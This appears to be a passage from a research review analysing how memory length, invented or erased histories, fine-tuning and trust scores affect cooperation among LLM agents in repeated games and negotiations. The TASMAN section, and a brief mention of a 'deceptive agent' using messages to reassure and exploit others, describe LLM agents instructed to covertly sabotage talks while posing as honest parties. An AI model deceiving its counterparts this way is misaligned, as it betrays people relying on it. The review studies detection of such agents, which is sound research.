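The researchers attribute the difference to how each model interprets its memories. They collected the sentences in which agents explained their choices using words such as "remember", "history" and "previous". A language model trained to detect sentiment rated these sentences from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). Gemini's average rating was clearly positive at a history length of 0, fell as records grew longer and was negative at 3. Gemma's sentences became less negative as its records grew.

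Agents that have experienced more defections have more negative events to write about, so the falling sentiment could be a result of the collapse instead of its cause. To address this, the researchers repeated the analysis for the first 30 steps, before cooperation rates had settled, and found the same decline. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a record of three dealings can fill up in three steps. By step 30, agents with long records may already have experienced many more defections than agents with no record. Giving agents identical records and comparing what the two models write about them would be a cleaner test.

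Sentiment also predicts behavior poorly when comparing the two models. Gemma's sentences in the first 30 steps were negative on average at every history length, yet its agents with the longest records cooperated in 77% of decisions over the whole run. An agent can write negatively about past defections and still cooperate.

### Accidents that stay in view

The program flips 3% of actions at random, so an agent that chooses to cooperate sometimes defects by accident. These accidental defections are another possible explanation for the collapse among Gemini agents. The estimates that follow are this report's own, based on the researchers' settings.

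An agent with 17 neighbors that all mean to cooperate sees 17 × 0.03 = 0.51 accidental defections per step, or about one every two steps. Without a record, the accident is gone from view at the next step. With a record, it stays until newer dealings with that neighbor replace it. The chance that the agent's records contain at least one accident is

1 − 0.97^(17 × history length),

which comes to 40% at a history length of 1, 65% at 2 and 79% at 3. With the longest records, an agent surrounded by well-meaning neighbors can usually see that at least one of them has defected against it.

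Defection can spread if the agent retaliates. Suppose each of 17 neighbors has some small chance per step of defecting in response to a defection it can see. If the defection is visible for one step, it leads to more than one further defection on average when that chance exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. If it is visible for three steps, the threshold falls to about 2%.

A neighbor may also defect by accident just before moving out of range, and that defection is still the latest entry in the record when the two agents meet again. Agents that have scattered meet less often, so they have fewer chances to replace old defections with better experiences.

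The particles in the original model were less vulnerable to accidental defections because they responded to the share of cooperators around them. If one of 17 cooperating neighbors defects by accident, the share is still 94%. The students in Suzuki and colleagues' game behaved similarly, cooperating more and moving less when at least half of their neighbors had been cooperating. A reciprocity score that averages over several dealings would also reduce the effect of an accident.

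### When an agent can excuse a defection

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, work out when an agent should treat a single defection as an accident. Let ε be the chance that an action is flipped, and let p be how likely the agent thought it was, before seeing the action, that the partner meant to cooperate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a defection was an accident is

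pε / (pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε)).

This is above one half only if p is greater than 1 − ε. If 3% of actions are flipped, the agent must have been more than 97% sure of its partner beforehand. When accidents are rarer, an agent has to trust its partner more to believe that one has happened.

Three remembered dealings cannot justify that much trust, because in the beta reputation system a partner needs 32 good acts and no bad ones to score above 0.97. After two good acts the score is 0.75, and if the agent uses this as its value of p, the chance that a defection in the third dealing was an accident is only about 8%. Three dealings are enough to suggest that the defection might have been an accident, but too few to show that it probably was. An agent could still reason that most of its other neighbors cooperate, so this one probably meant to as well.

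Agents that make this kind of inference can cope with occasional accidents. Mahadew and Shock simulated pairs of programmed agents, some of which inferred their partner's intentions while others took every action at face value. With 5% of actions flipped, pairs that inferred intentions cooperated more. But as the flip rate rose from 10% to 15%, their cooperation collapsed to about 25%, as each agent's suspicions fed the other's.

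LLM agents do not necessarily make the inference unprompted. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* that GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in all the others. When they told the model that its partner sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in the third round.

Cooperation can also be hard to restore. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), pairs of Gemma 3 12B agents played 30 rounds with 10% of actions flipped. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. The two then retaliated out of step, like the tit-for-tat agents A and B in the first section, and by round 20 they had settled into mutual defection that lasted to the end. Across the games, agents whose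 only goal was their own payoff returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9% of the time without messages and 22% with them. With messages, an agent can explain a slip or promise to cooperate next time, which it cannot do through a list of past moves.

A later Gemini model was less affected by old defections. When Pal and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the previous two rounds, it always cooperated if both players had cooperated in the latest one, even if the partner had exploited it in the round before. Claude Sonnet 4 defected in the same situation. An accidental defection that stayed in the record would have little effect on an agent like Gemini 2.5 Pro once its partner had cooperated again.

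### Why accidents are only part of the explanation

Agents without records also see accidental defections, because they can observe their neighbors' current actions. If an agent has 17 neighbors who all mean to cooperate, at least one defects by accident in 40% of steps. Gemini agents without records still cooperated about 90% of the time.

Accidents also seem to have been a minor source of defection in the runs where records reduced cooperation most. If the reported rates count actions after the random flips, a population that always meant to cooperate would have a cooperation rate of 0.97. Gemini agents with neither records nor personalities came close, at 0.962, which implies that nearly four in five of their defections were accidental. With personalities, the rate was 0.899, which implies that about seven in ten defections were deliberate. Accidents should therefore matter most among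 agents without personalities, but records reduced cooperation much less among those agents.

The Gemma results are further evidence that accidental defections are not a sufficient cause. A Gemma agent with 23 cooperative neighbors and a history length of 3 would have at least one accidental defection in its records 88% of the time, yet Gemma agents cooperated more when their records were longer.

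Running the swarm without random flips would test the explanation directly. If cooperation among Gemini agents still collapsed, the more likely trigger would be deliberate defection by agents whose personalities inclined them to it. Random flips could still worsen the collapse without having started it.

### One action for all neighbors

An agent in the swarm makes one choice per step that applies to all its neighbors, as in Fardnia and colleagues' experiment. Suppose 16 of an agent's 17 neighbors cooperate and one defects. If payoffs add up across neighbors, the agent earns 16 − 2 = 14 points by cooperating. It can punish the defector only by defecting against everyone, which earns it 32 − 1 = 31 points but leaves each of the 16 cooperators 3 points worse off. If they all defect in return, the agent loses 17 points per step even while defecting, and would do better on its own. This may be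 why the population ended up scattered.

An agent can respond to one neighbor by moving away from it, but this also changes its distance from all the others. Diau's agents would keep scores and choose separately for each partner, so the swarm tests only part of the proposed design.

Another experiment by Tirapongprasert and colleagues shows what can happen when agents cannot withhold help from a particular partner. Groups of four agents shared a resource that some of them had to maintain at their own expense. Without messages, a deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 points per round, compared with 2.14 for each of the others. When messages were allowed, the deceptive agent used them to reassure the others and earned 7.13 points, while they earned 1.38 each. In the two-player games, where agents could refuse to help a deceiver, deceptive agents died out in an evolutionary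 calculation when messages were allowed.

Fardnia's Mistral agents nearly always cooperated, even though they also had to choose a single action for all their neighbors. Each had at most seven neighbors, so a defection affected fewer agents than it would in a crowded part of the swarm.

### Short records and different models

The researchers compare the collapse among Gemini agents to an older model in which agents with longer memories get trapped punishing one another. Horváth, Kovářík and Mengel (2012), in *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation*, simulated networked agents that learned about others from their own dealings and their neighbors'. Cooperation didn't emerge if memory was too short. A memory of around 5 to 10 periods could produce largely cooperative societies, and longer memory was harmful.

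Whether the swarm fits this pattern depends on whether memory is counted in total or per neighbor. Horváth and colleagues limit the total number of interactions an agent can consider, while agents in the swarm can consider up to three with each neighbor. With 17 neighbors, a history length of 1 already gives an agent 17 interactions to consider, more than the range that worked best in the older model. But one interaction with each neighbor is very little evidence of whether that neighbor is reliable. The swarm cannot show whether remembering more than three interactions with the same partner would help. *The Memory Curse* examines this question using histories of more than three rounds.

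The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash may not apply to newer models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%. Across generations of Google's models, the rate rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. These figures don't measure how models respond to partner records, but a model more willing to cooperate may also react differently to a defection in a partner's record.

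## Fixed partners with short and long histories

Agents in the swarm saw at most three past dealings with any neighbor. *The Memory Curse* tested histories of up to 80 rounds between agents that never changed partners. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of its 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, agents cooperated in nearly every round even with the longest histories.

### Four games and nine history lengths

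The researchers used seven freely available models and four games. In each game, two or three copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds. The table gives a player's points per round:

| | Everyone cooperates | Everyone defects | Player defects alone | Cooperation pays from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 200 | 100 | 300 | 0.5 |
| Public goods game | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
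| Traveler's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Trust game | 10 | 4 | 20 | 0.63 |

In the public goods game, each of three players keeps one point or puts it into a pot, which grows by half before all three share it equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but whoever made it gets 2 points extra and the other loses 2, so each gains by claiming slightly less than the other. Cooperating means claiming 5. In the trust game, the two players have different payoffs. One earns 20 by defecting alone, while the other earns only 6 by doing the same.

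The last column gives the lowest continuation probability at which cooperating earns at least as much as defecting, using the first section's calculation for partners that never forgive. The prompt included a 99% chance of another round and an instruction to maximize total long-run payoff, so weak incentives cannot explain a decline in cooperation.

Before each move, an agent saw everyone's choices in the most recent rounds, along with its own points, and reasoned briefly in writing. The history length was 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, with three runs at each length. The paper describes no random flips like those in the swarm, so the defections were the models' own choices. These are some of the cooperation rates, in percent:

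| History length | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 1.4 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 44.9 | 31.8 | 20.4 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, traveler's dilemma | 25.9 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 50.2 | 34.7 | 61.9 | 8.0 |
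| Mistral 7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 37.6 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods game | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

### Why agents needed some memory

Agents that can't see past rounds can't reward or punish each other for them, so the game amounts to a series of one-shot games. In the public goods and trust games, agents without a visible history cooperated in less than 15% of decisions, except for Mistral in the public goods game (66%). In the prisoner's dilemma, showing agents a single past round raised cooperation to 99% or more for all seven models.

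Gemma agents never contributed to the pot with one round of history, but did so 74% of the time with two. If copies of one model simply repeat what the group has just done, they will stay at the level of cooperation reached in the first rounds. This may be why so many cooperation rates with one round of history are exactly 100% or close to zero.

Between history lengths 2 and 80, cooperation fell in all 18 of the affected combinations, by a median of 39 percentage points. The drops ranged from 3 points for Mistral in the trust game to 85 for GPT-OSS-120B in the same game. The prisoner's dilemma was the least affected game, with five of the seven models almost always cooperating at every length from 1 upward. GPT-OSS-20B was the clear exception. As its cooperation fell from 92.1% to 20.6%, its average earnings fell from 189 to 114 points per round.

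Most of the ten unaffected combinations were far below 95% without a history, and Qwen dipped to 90% in the trust game at a length of 10, so the paper's claim that all ten stayed at or above 95% at every history length is slightly too strong. It is also unclear how many of the ten really resist a bad history, because when two agents never defect, a longer history only gives them more evidence that cooperation works. There is some evidence of resistance in the public goods game, where one Qwen agent contributed even after another player had defected, to signal that cooperation was still possible.

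The researchers attribute the decline to defections staying in the prompt, as accidents did in the swarm. At a history length of 80, each defection and any retaliation it provokes stay there for 80 rounds, and defections eventually fill most of the prompt.

The agents' written reasoning fits this account. In the trust game, a Gemma agent that could see two rounds answered a defection by cooperating, hoping to break the pattern. Another Gemma agent, which could see 80 rounds, decided to keep defecting because its partner "continues to consistently choose" defection. In the public goods game, a GPT-OSS-20B agent that could see 20 rounds resolved to contribute only after both other players had contributed in the same round. If all three players adopt that rule after a round of defection, none of them will be the first to contribute again.

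Cooperation could also vary widely between runs with long histories. In the traveler's dilemma with a history length of 40, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in an average of 34% of decisions, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across three runs. The agents must have cooperated most of the time in some runs and hardly at all in others, so the average doesn't describe any of the runs well.

### Replacing the record

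A longer history gives the model more text to read as well as more defections to read about, and long prompts alone might impair its play. To separate the two, the researchers kept the history at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced all except the most recent ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The cooperation rates, in percent, were:

| | Last 2 rounds only | Last 80 rounds, all real | 78 invented rounds and last 2 real |
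|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 |

The histories in the second and third columns are equally long, so prompt length cannot explain the difference between them. This comparison is the paper's strongest test, and it shows that the content of the record causes most of the decline in this game.

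Llama 3.3 cooperated 97% of the time with the invented record and 51% of the time when it saw only the last two rounds, although both conditions hid the old defections. These results therefore don't show that hiding old defections is enough to produce rates like those in the third column. The invented rounds also gave the agent false evidence that its partner had been reliable for a long time, which an honest record could not have provided.

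Real rounds soon had more influence than the invented ones. With 40 real rounds and 40 invented ones, Gemma cooperated in 11% of decisions, about the same as with a plain history of 40 rounds.

In the traveler's dilemma, the researchers also tried an invented history that mixed cooperation with defection. When only the last two rounds were real, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time after a purely cooperative invented history and 3% after the mixed one. Mistral's rate fell from 52% to 29%, while the two Llama models stayed at about 100%. The Llama models may have kept cooperating because old defections don't affect them, or because their mixed history contained few defections. The second explanation would hold if the researchers, who based the mix on actual play, used each model's own games.

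### Erasing the defections of a partner that keeps defecting

In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues deleted old defections from the agents' history and saw no recovery in cooperation. Four models from OpenAI and Google played 20 rounds against a program that always defected. After 14 rounds, the researchers erased the opponent's defections from the history, cut the history to the last three or seven rounds, or left it unchanged. The 48 runs produced 3,840 match records. Averaged over all four treatments, cooperation was 25.6% before the change and 20.1% after it.

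Cooperation fell by 5.1 points when Monoli and colleagues erased the defections from the history, and by 5.4 points in the control group, where they left the history alone. This result contradicts their conclusion that erasing the evidence "deepens the collapse of cooperation".

Much of the decline comes from the opening round rather than the change in round 14. Agents that could see the history all cooperated in the opening round, before they had experienced a defection, and seldom cooperated afterward. This raises their average for the first 14 rounds by about 6 points, which accounts for most of the later 7.6-point drop.

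There is only weak evidence that erasing defections helped. Among agents that received a history, cooperation fell by 4.2 points after the erasure and by 10.0 in the control group, a gap of about 6 points. In the other half of the runs, agents received no history, so there was nothing to erase, but the same two treatments still differed by 5.3 points in the opposite direction. Only chance can explain that difference, so chance could also produce a gap of about 6 points.

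This result is compatible with that of the replaced-history test because the agents faced different kinds of partners. In the trust game, the partner was another LLM agent, so an agent that started cooperating again could get cooperation in return. Monoli's agents faced an opponent that defected in every remaining round. Each new defection replaced the evidence that the researchers had erased, and a history of the last three rounds still contained three defections. Defection is also the best reply to such an opponent whatever the record shows, so an agent trying to earn points was right not to resume cooperating.

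The erasure was also incomplete. In half the runs, agents wrote reflections on the game, and these stayed in the prompt. A note that the opponent has consistently defected preserves what the erasure removed. After the erasure, cooperation fell by 9.3 points when agents wrote reflections and by 0.8 when they did not. Monoli and colleagues interpret this difference as agents anchoring on their own earlier reasoning. That is plausible, but cooperation also fell more with reflections in the control group (7.8 points compared with 2.9), where the researchers erased nothing.

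The reflections are the more useful part of this experiment for someone designing an agent's memory. A written opinion of a partner, or a reciprocity score, summarizes evidence from earlier rounds, so an agent that keeps it still has some of that information after those rounds are deleted from the transcript.

### Partners with unequal memories

When two agents with long histories stop cooperating, it is hard to tell whether long memory made them defect or each was responding sensibly to the other. In the history-length study, agents that could see 2 rounds were therefore paired with agents that could see 80.

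In the trust game, the agent with the longer history cooperated less in all five models tested. The gap was largest for Llama 4 Scout (32% cooperation with the short history and 4% with the long one) and smallest for Mistral (41% and 31%). Both agents had played the same game, so their partners' behavior alone cannot explain the gap. Their roles might explain it, because the trust game gives its two players different payoffs and the agent with the short history was always player 1. Swapping the roles would have shown whether they caused the gap.

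Results were less uniform in the public goods game, which treats all players alike. When one agent with a short history played with two that had long ones, the agent with the short history contributed more than the other two among GPT-OSS-20B agents (38% compared with 5%) and Mistral agents (71% compared with 49%). The gap was only 5 points for Gemma and practically zero for the two Llama models.

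Replacing one of three short-memory agents with a long-memory agent lowered the group's cooperation from 47% to 28% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 76% to 62% for Mistral, which fits the paper's description of long-memory agents as spreading distrust through a group. But for Llama 4 Scout, the same change raised cooperation from 83% to 89%, and with two long-memory agents it reached 90%. Scout's cooperation fell only when all three agents had long memories. Those groups averaged 46%, and their results varied greatly from run to run.

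The short-memory agent also lost points by forgetting. Under the rules of the public goods game, the contribution rates for GPT-OSS-20B imply that this agent earned about 0.86 points per round and each of its partners about 1.19. A player can guarantee itself 1 point per round by never contributing. Short memory seemed to help in a group of similar agents, but here it made the agent easy to exploit.

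### What the agents wrote

The researchers counted words in about 378,000 samples of the agents' reasoning. As history length rose from 2 to 80, defensive words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about equally common in all five models they report. Words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer, by 7% for Llama 4 Scout and by 57% for GPT-OSS-20B. Agents with long histories apparently wrote less about what cooperation could bring, rather than becoming more suspicious.

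A second count compared forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "reputation", with terms about risk and past patterns. At a length of 80, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the total in the ten combinations where cooperation lasted and 34% in the other 18.

As with the sentiment ratings in the swarm, the change in wording may result from defection rather than cause it. The word lists also build part of the result into the measure. "Maintain cooperation" counts as forward-looking, so an agent raises the score just by saying it intends to keep cooperating. "Consistently" counts as dwelling on the past, even when a Llama 4 Scout agent used it to note that both players had always cooperated.

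### Training a model to look ahead

To test whether forward-looking reasoning causes cooperation, the researchers trained Mistral 7B on examples of it. The examples came from reasoning that six models had written in the public goods game. Another model, Llama 3.3, rated each sample for its focus on the future, its coherence and its engagement with the history. After further filtering, 1,751 samples remained. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, leaving the original model unchanged.

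At a history length of 80, the trained model cooperated far more than the original in all four games:

| | Original | Trained | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% | 14.7 |
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% | 49.6 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% | 79.3 |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% | 65.2 |

The model had trained on only one of these games, so it had learned something general. Memorizing the label of the cooperative move would not have been enough in the traveler's dilemma, where that label differs from the one in the training examples. However, at some history lengths, 12% to 25% of traveler's dilemma runs still ended in a race to undercut the other player.

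The training may have taught Mistral to think ahead, or simply to cooperate. The researchers selected the training samples for their reasoning and ignored the move that followed, but 98% of the samples ended in cooperation. The training also raised cooperation in the trust game from 38% to 92% at a history length of 2, where there was little history to overcome. Training a second copy on equally cooperative samples with little mention of the future would help distinguish between the two explanations.

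The paper reports no games between the trained model and a defector. A model that always cooperates would have a 100% cooperation rate with its own copies, but any defector could exploit it indefinitely. Diau's design depends on agents that help less when a partner keeps exploiting them, and a high cooperation rate between copies does not show that the model does this.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) ran a test of this kind on a simpler intervention, a one-sentence reminder that the best move for a single round may not bring the highest total. Models played 30 rounds against programmed partners, some generous and others extortionate, profiting at the model's expense. The reminder helped the reasoning model Qwen3-8B distinguish between them, widening the gap between its cooperation rates with generous and extortionate partners from 53 to 80 percentage points. It did not help an instruction-tuned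 Llama model. It is also not a general fix for long histories, since the prompts in *The Memory Curse* already told agents to look beyond the current round.

### Choosing without reasoning

In another test, the researchers had agents give only their move, without writing any reasoning first. At a history length of 80, this raised cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations, lowered it in four and made no difference in seven. The largest change was in the trust game, where Llama 3.3 cooperated in 7% of decisions with reasoning and 100% without.

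The paper concludes that reasoning makes long histories more harmful. Its example for each model is the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation most, which makes the effect look more consistent than it was. But reasoning raised the share of decisions in which Gemma contributed to the public pot from 0% to 53%.

Several models run without reasoning hardly responded to the record. Without reasoning, Gemma's contribution rate was 0% at every history length except 3, where it was 79%. Memory doesn't easily explain that jump, which suggests that something else differed in those runs. Llama 3.3 always cooperated in three of the four games at nearly every history length. Bad histories therefore didn't affect its choices in those cases, but it also wasn't reciprocating its partner's behavior.

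The two GPT-OSS models did respond to the record, and reasoning made little difference. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 71.5 points between history lengths 2 and 80, both with and without reasoning. Long histories can therefore reduce cooperation even without written reasoning.

### An agent's own last move

A transcript also lists what the agent itself did, and a model might continue its own pattern whatever its partner does. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, measured this in 10,000 games of ten rounds each, in which five commercial models played copies of themselves. Let p(CD) be the cooperation rate after rounds in which the agent cooperated and its partner defected, and define the other three combinations similarly. The researchers calculated two quantities:

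reciprocity = ½ × [(p(CC) − p(CD)) + (p(DC) − p(DD))]

persistence = ½ × [(p(CC) − p(DC)) + (p(CD) − p(DD))]

Reciprocity compares how often an agent cooperates after its partner cooperates with how often it cooperates after its partner defects. Persistence makes the same comparison for the agent's own last move. Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0.

| | Reciprocity | Persistence |
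|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 |

In all five models, an agent's next move depended more on its own last move than on its partner's, although the difference was small for Claude. Qwen cooperated slightly less after its partner had cooperated.

If agents tend to repeat themselves, they can keep defecting after the original cause is gone. This might add to the harm done by long transcripts, which show a model many examples of its own past defections. In the last round of its game, one GPT-OSS-20B agent with an 80-round history restated the last line of the record, in which all three players had defected, and defected again. Han's study did not test this effect, because its agents never played more than ten rounds and the researchers did not vary the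 history length.

The persistence figures also call for caution because Han's team told half the agents in every round that they were cooperative and the other half that they were selfish. An agent with a fixed instruction tends to behave the same way throughout, so its last move predicts its next one even if it ignores the record. This matters most for Qwen, whose cooperation rate differed by about 70 points or more between the two instructions, with the "selfish" agents cooperating more. The result for GPT-5.4 Nano is more convincing because the instructions made almost no difference to it at most payoff sizes, yet its persistence was still twice its reciprocity. Han's team calls the comparison descriptive and draws no causal conclusion from it.

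Pal and colleagues avoided this problem in the experiment described in the first section by assigning the previous round, so the agent's last move did not reflect its character. By Han's formulas, the GRIM-like rule they found in GPT-4o has reciprocity and persistence scores of 0.5 each. Claude Sonnet 4's rule has a reciprocity of 0.5 and a persistence of −0.5. Those were different models with different prompts, but the results show that LLM agents do not always follow their own last move more than their partner's.

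### From a transcript to a score

The experiments with long histories are a reason for caution about building partner-specific memory by pasting a long raw transcript into the prompt. They do not test the rest of Diau's design, because the agents kept no reciprocity score and could not leave a partner. Agents in the swarm could at least move away, though longer records also reduced cooperation among the Gemini agents there.

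Replacing the transcript with a score would change what the model reads. Under the moving average with decay described earlier, with the old score weighted at 0.7, a single defection lowers the score by less than 0.01 once ten helpful acts have followed it. An 80-round transcript still includes that defection in full. A score for the partner also leaves out the agent's own moves, so the model would see no pattern of its own past defections to continue. Models may or may not cooperate more when they receive only a score. Sarker and colleagues examined this by carrying trust scores from one negotiation to the next.

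A score would not get a pair out of mutual defection, since each agent's continued defection keeps its score low. One of them has to cooperate before its partner has earned it. Generous tit-for-tat and the random element in Sen's rule both make this possible. An LLM agent would need something similar in its prompt or training.

Changing partners might help the agents in such a pair, because cooperation was higher early in these games. With 80 visible rounds, Gemma agents averaged 5.2 points per round over the whole trust game, but 6.3 when the researchers gave earlier rounds more weight. Any improvement would not last if cooperation also declined in the new pair, which is likely when every available partner is a copy of the same model.

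Showing an agent only the last few rounds is the simplest remedy, and for most of the affected models it worked better than either no history or a long one. But it protects cooperation only among agents that intend to cooperate, because an agent that sees two rounds cannot distinguish a partner that failed to cooperate once by mistake from one that refuses every third round.

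## Trust scores carried from one negotiation to the next

An agent that keeps a trust score for each partner instead of a transcript has far less to read about past defections, but it still has to act on the score. Sarker and colleagues tested this with a negotiation game called TASMAN (Trust-Augmented Strategic Multi-Agent Negotiation), in which agents carry only a private score for each partner from one game to the next. Most agents soon gave their lowest score to the one partner that was secretly working against them. But the scores clearly increased the number of agreements only when the prompt also explained how to use them, and the size of the increase depended on the model.

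### Four honest parties and a saboteur

TASMAN adapts a game from *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), in which six parties with conflicting interests negotiate over a project such as an airport. GPT-4 agents reached a deal in 81% of games when all six were willing to compromise, and in 58% to 63% when one had instructions to sabotage the talks. The games were independent, so agents could not learn from one game whom to distrust in the next.

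In TASMAN, the same five parties negotiate 20 times, each time over a different problem. In the first game, a delivery company called SkyDrop negotiates permits for freight hubs on Chicago's streets with the city's transport department, a privacy coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board. They have to settle five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible deals. Each party privately values every deal on a scale up to 100 and has a minimum, which it gets if the talks fail.

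The parties take turns proposing a complete deal, and the other four vote on it. A deal needs four of the five votes, counting the proposer's own, and the first deal to pass ends the game. If none passes within 15 rounds, the talks fail.

One party, always the aviation safety board, secretly wants the negotiations to fail. It poses as an ordinary negotiator, and its prompt includes a warning that a constant blocker loses influence. A deal can pass with one rejection, so the saboteur can block it only if an honest party rejects it too. Every game has at least seven deals that all four honest parties could accept, so they never need the saboteur's vote.

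Suppose a proposal gives SkyDrop its first choice on four issues and its second choice on noise control. In the first game, SkyDrop would score 83 points from this deal and 62 if talks failed. If SkyDrop rejects the proposal to hold out for something better, and the saboteur rejects it too, the deal fails and SkyDrop may end up with 62 points instead of 83.

SkyDrop might well do this because it is a "hard bargainer", instructed to reject offers that barely clear its minimum unless it has strong evidence that the others will concede no more. The other honest role is the dealmaker, which is content with any acceptable deal that includes one or two of its favorite options. The main setting has two hard bargainers and two dealmakers. Another has one hard bargainer and three dealmakers, but it also uses different private values, so comparing the two settings does not isolate the effect of having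 fewer hard bargainers.

### Three kinds of score and two kinds of prompt

After each game, every agent reads the full transcript and revises its score for each partner, a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5. The agent never sees that transcript again. Agents use one of the three methods described earlier: a beta score that code calculates from the model's counts of good and bad acts, a moving average based on a rubric, or a moving average based on the model's free-form judgment. The rubric covers a partner's blame for deals that narrowly failed, how much support its own proposals attract, how often those proposals fail by a single vote, how often it rejects deals that most others accept, and how often its votes contradict its stated priorities.

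The researchers wrote two versions of the prompt. The scores-only version lists the scores and explains that a high one means a partner has negotiated reliably and in good faith. The other version also advises agents on how to use the scores. It tells them that a tolerable deal is probably close to the best available if high-scoring partners propose and support it, but that the same deal from a low-scoring partner deserves suspicion. It adds that a party that keeps saying one thing and voting another may be impossible to win over, so a proposer should satisfy everyone else. This advice comes close to describing the saboteur and how to get around it, so any improvement with this version might come from the advice rather than the scores.

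Sarker and colleagues focus on two models, xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All five parties usually ran on the same model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini reached agreement in about 95% of games without trust scores, which left little room for improvement.

### Identifying the saboteur

An agent counts as detecting the saboteur if it gives the saboteur a lower score than every honest partner. Random ranking would do this a quarter of the time. By the fifth game of the main setting, agents detected the saboteur in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model, method and prompt.

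No method was best for both models. Across all 20 games of the main setting, Gemini agents detected the saboteur an average of about 98% of the time with free-form judgment and 74% to 77% with the rubric. Grok agents did better with the rubric, at 95% to 97%, than with free-form judgment, at 75% to 89%. The beta score came second for both models, at 89% to 95%.

Under free-form judgment, trust scores depend on what the model counts as trustworthy. Grok agents reported giving about half the weight to whether a partner behaved consistently, and Gemini agents about 40%. A saboteur that rejects nearly everything is consistent, so it can score well on this criterion. With free-form judgment and the scores-only prompt, Grok agents gave the saboteur an average score of 0.62, above the neutral starting value, while Gemini agents had lowered its score to about 0.2 by the last game.

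An agent's own role also influenced its judgment. With free-form judgment and instructions, Grok's hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average trust score of 0.56, while its dealmakers gave it 0.31. The agents' private reasoning suggests this was because hard bargainers often interpreted steady rejection as reliability, and dealmakers interpreted it as unwillingness to cooperate. The rubric and the beta score, which impose a shared definition, removed most of this difference.

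The rubric has a different weakness. Much of it counts rejections and failed proposals, and honest parties who bargain hard accumulate many of both. Its scores are also close together. Among Gemini agents, the saboteur averaged only 0.15 below the honest parties, so a small misjudgment could change the ranking. When these agents voted on an acceptable offer from a low-scoring proposer, the proposer was honest at least 70% of the time.

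The beta score distinguished honest parties from the saboteur mainly because the honest parties' scores rose, to between 0.75 and 0.80. The saboteur's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51 because agents recorded little evidence against it. Agents that dropped only partners scoring below 0.5 would therefore sometimes keep the saboteur, even though they ranked it last. An agent choosing among partners would do better to compare their scores than to use that cut-off.

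Detection also depended on which model played the saboteur. The researchers ran some games in which the saboteur used a different model from the honest agents. Across these and the matching single-model games, all with free-form scores and instructions, honest agents identified a Gemini saboteur in 97% to 99% of assessments and a Grok saboteur in 89% to 96%. All these figures come from conditions that favored detection, because the same party was the saboteur in every game, whereas roles changed between Ellawela's Avalon games. Because the roles were fixed, the games also don't show whether the models were more likely to suspect an aviation safety board than, for example, a couriers' guild.

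### What the scores did for agreement

To separate the effect of the scores from that of the instructions, the researchers ran three controls, all with the instructions in the prompt. In the first, every score stayed at 0.5. In the second, each partner received a new random score before every game. In the third, run only with Grok, agents received the scores that other Grok agents had formed under the scores-only prompt. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in agreement, with 200 games behind each figure:

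| | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one hard bargainer | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 41.5 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 36.5 |
| All scores fixed at 0.5, instructions | 36.5 | 49.0 | 41.5 | 31.0 |
| Random scores, instructions | 46.5 | 55.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 |
| Beta, scores only | 45.5 | 35.5 | 53.0 | 45.0 |
| Beta, old scores replayed with instructions | 49.0 | 66.0 | – | – |
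| Beta, instructions throughout | 50.5 | 68.5 | 50.5 | 46.0 |
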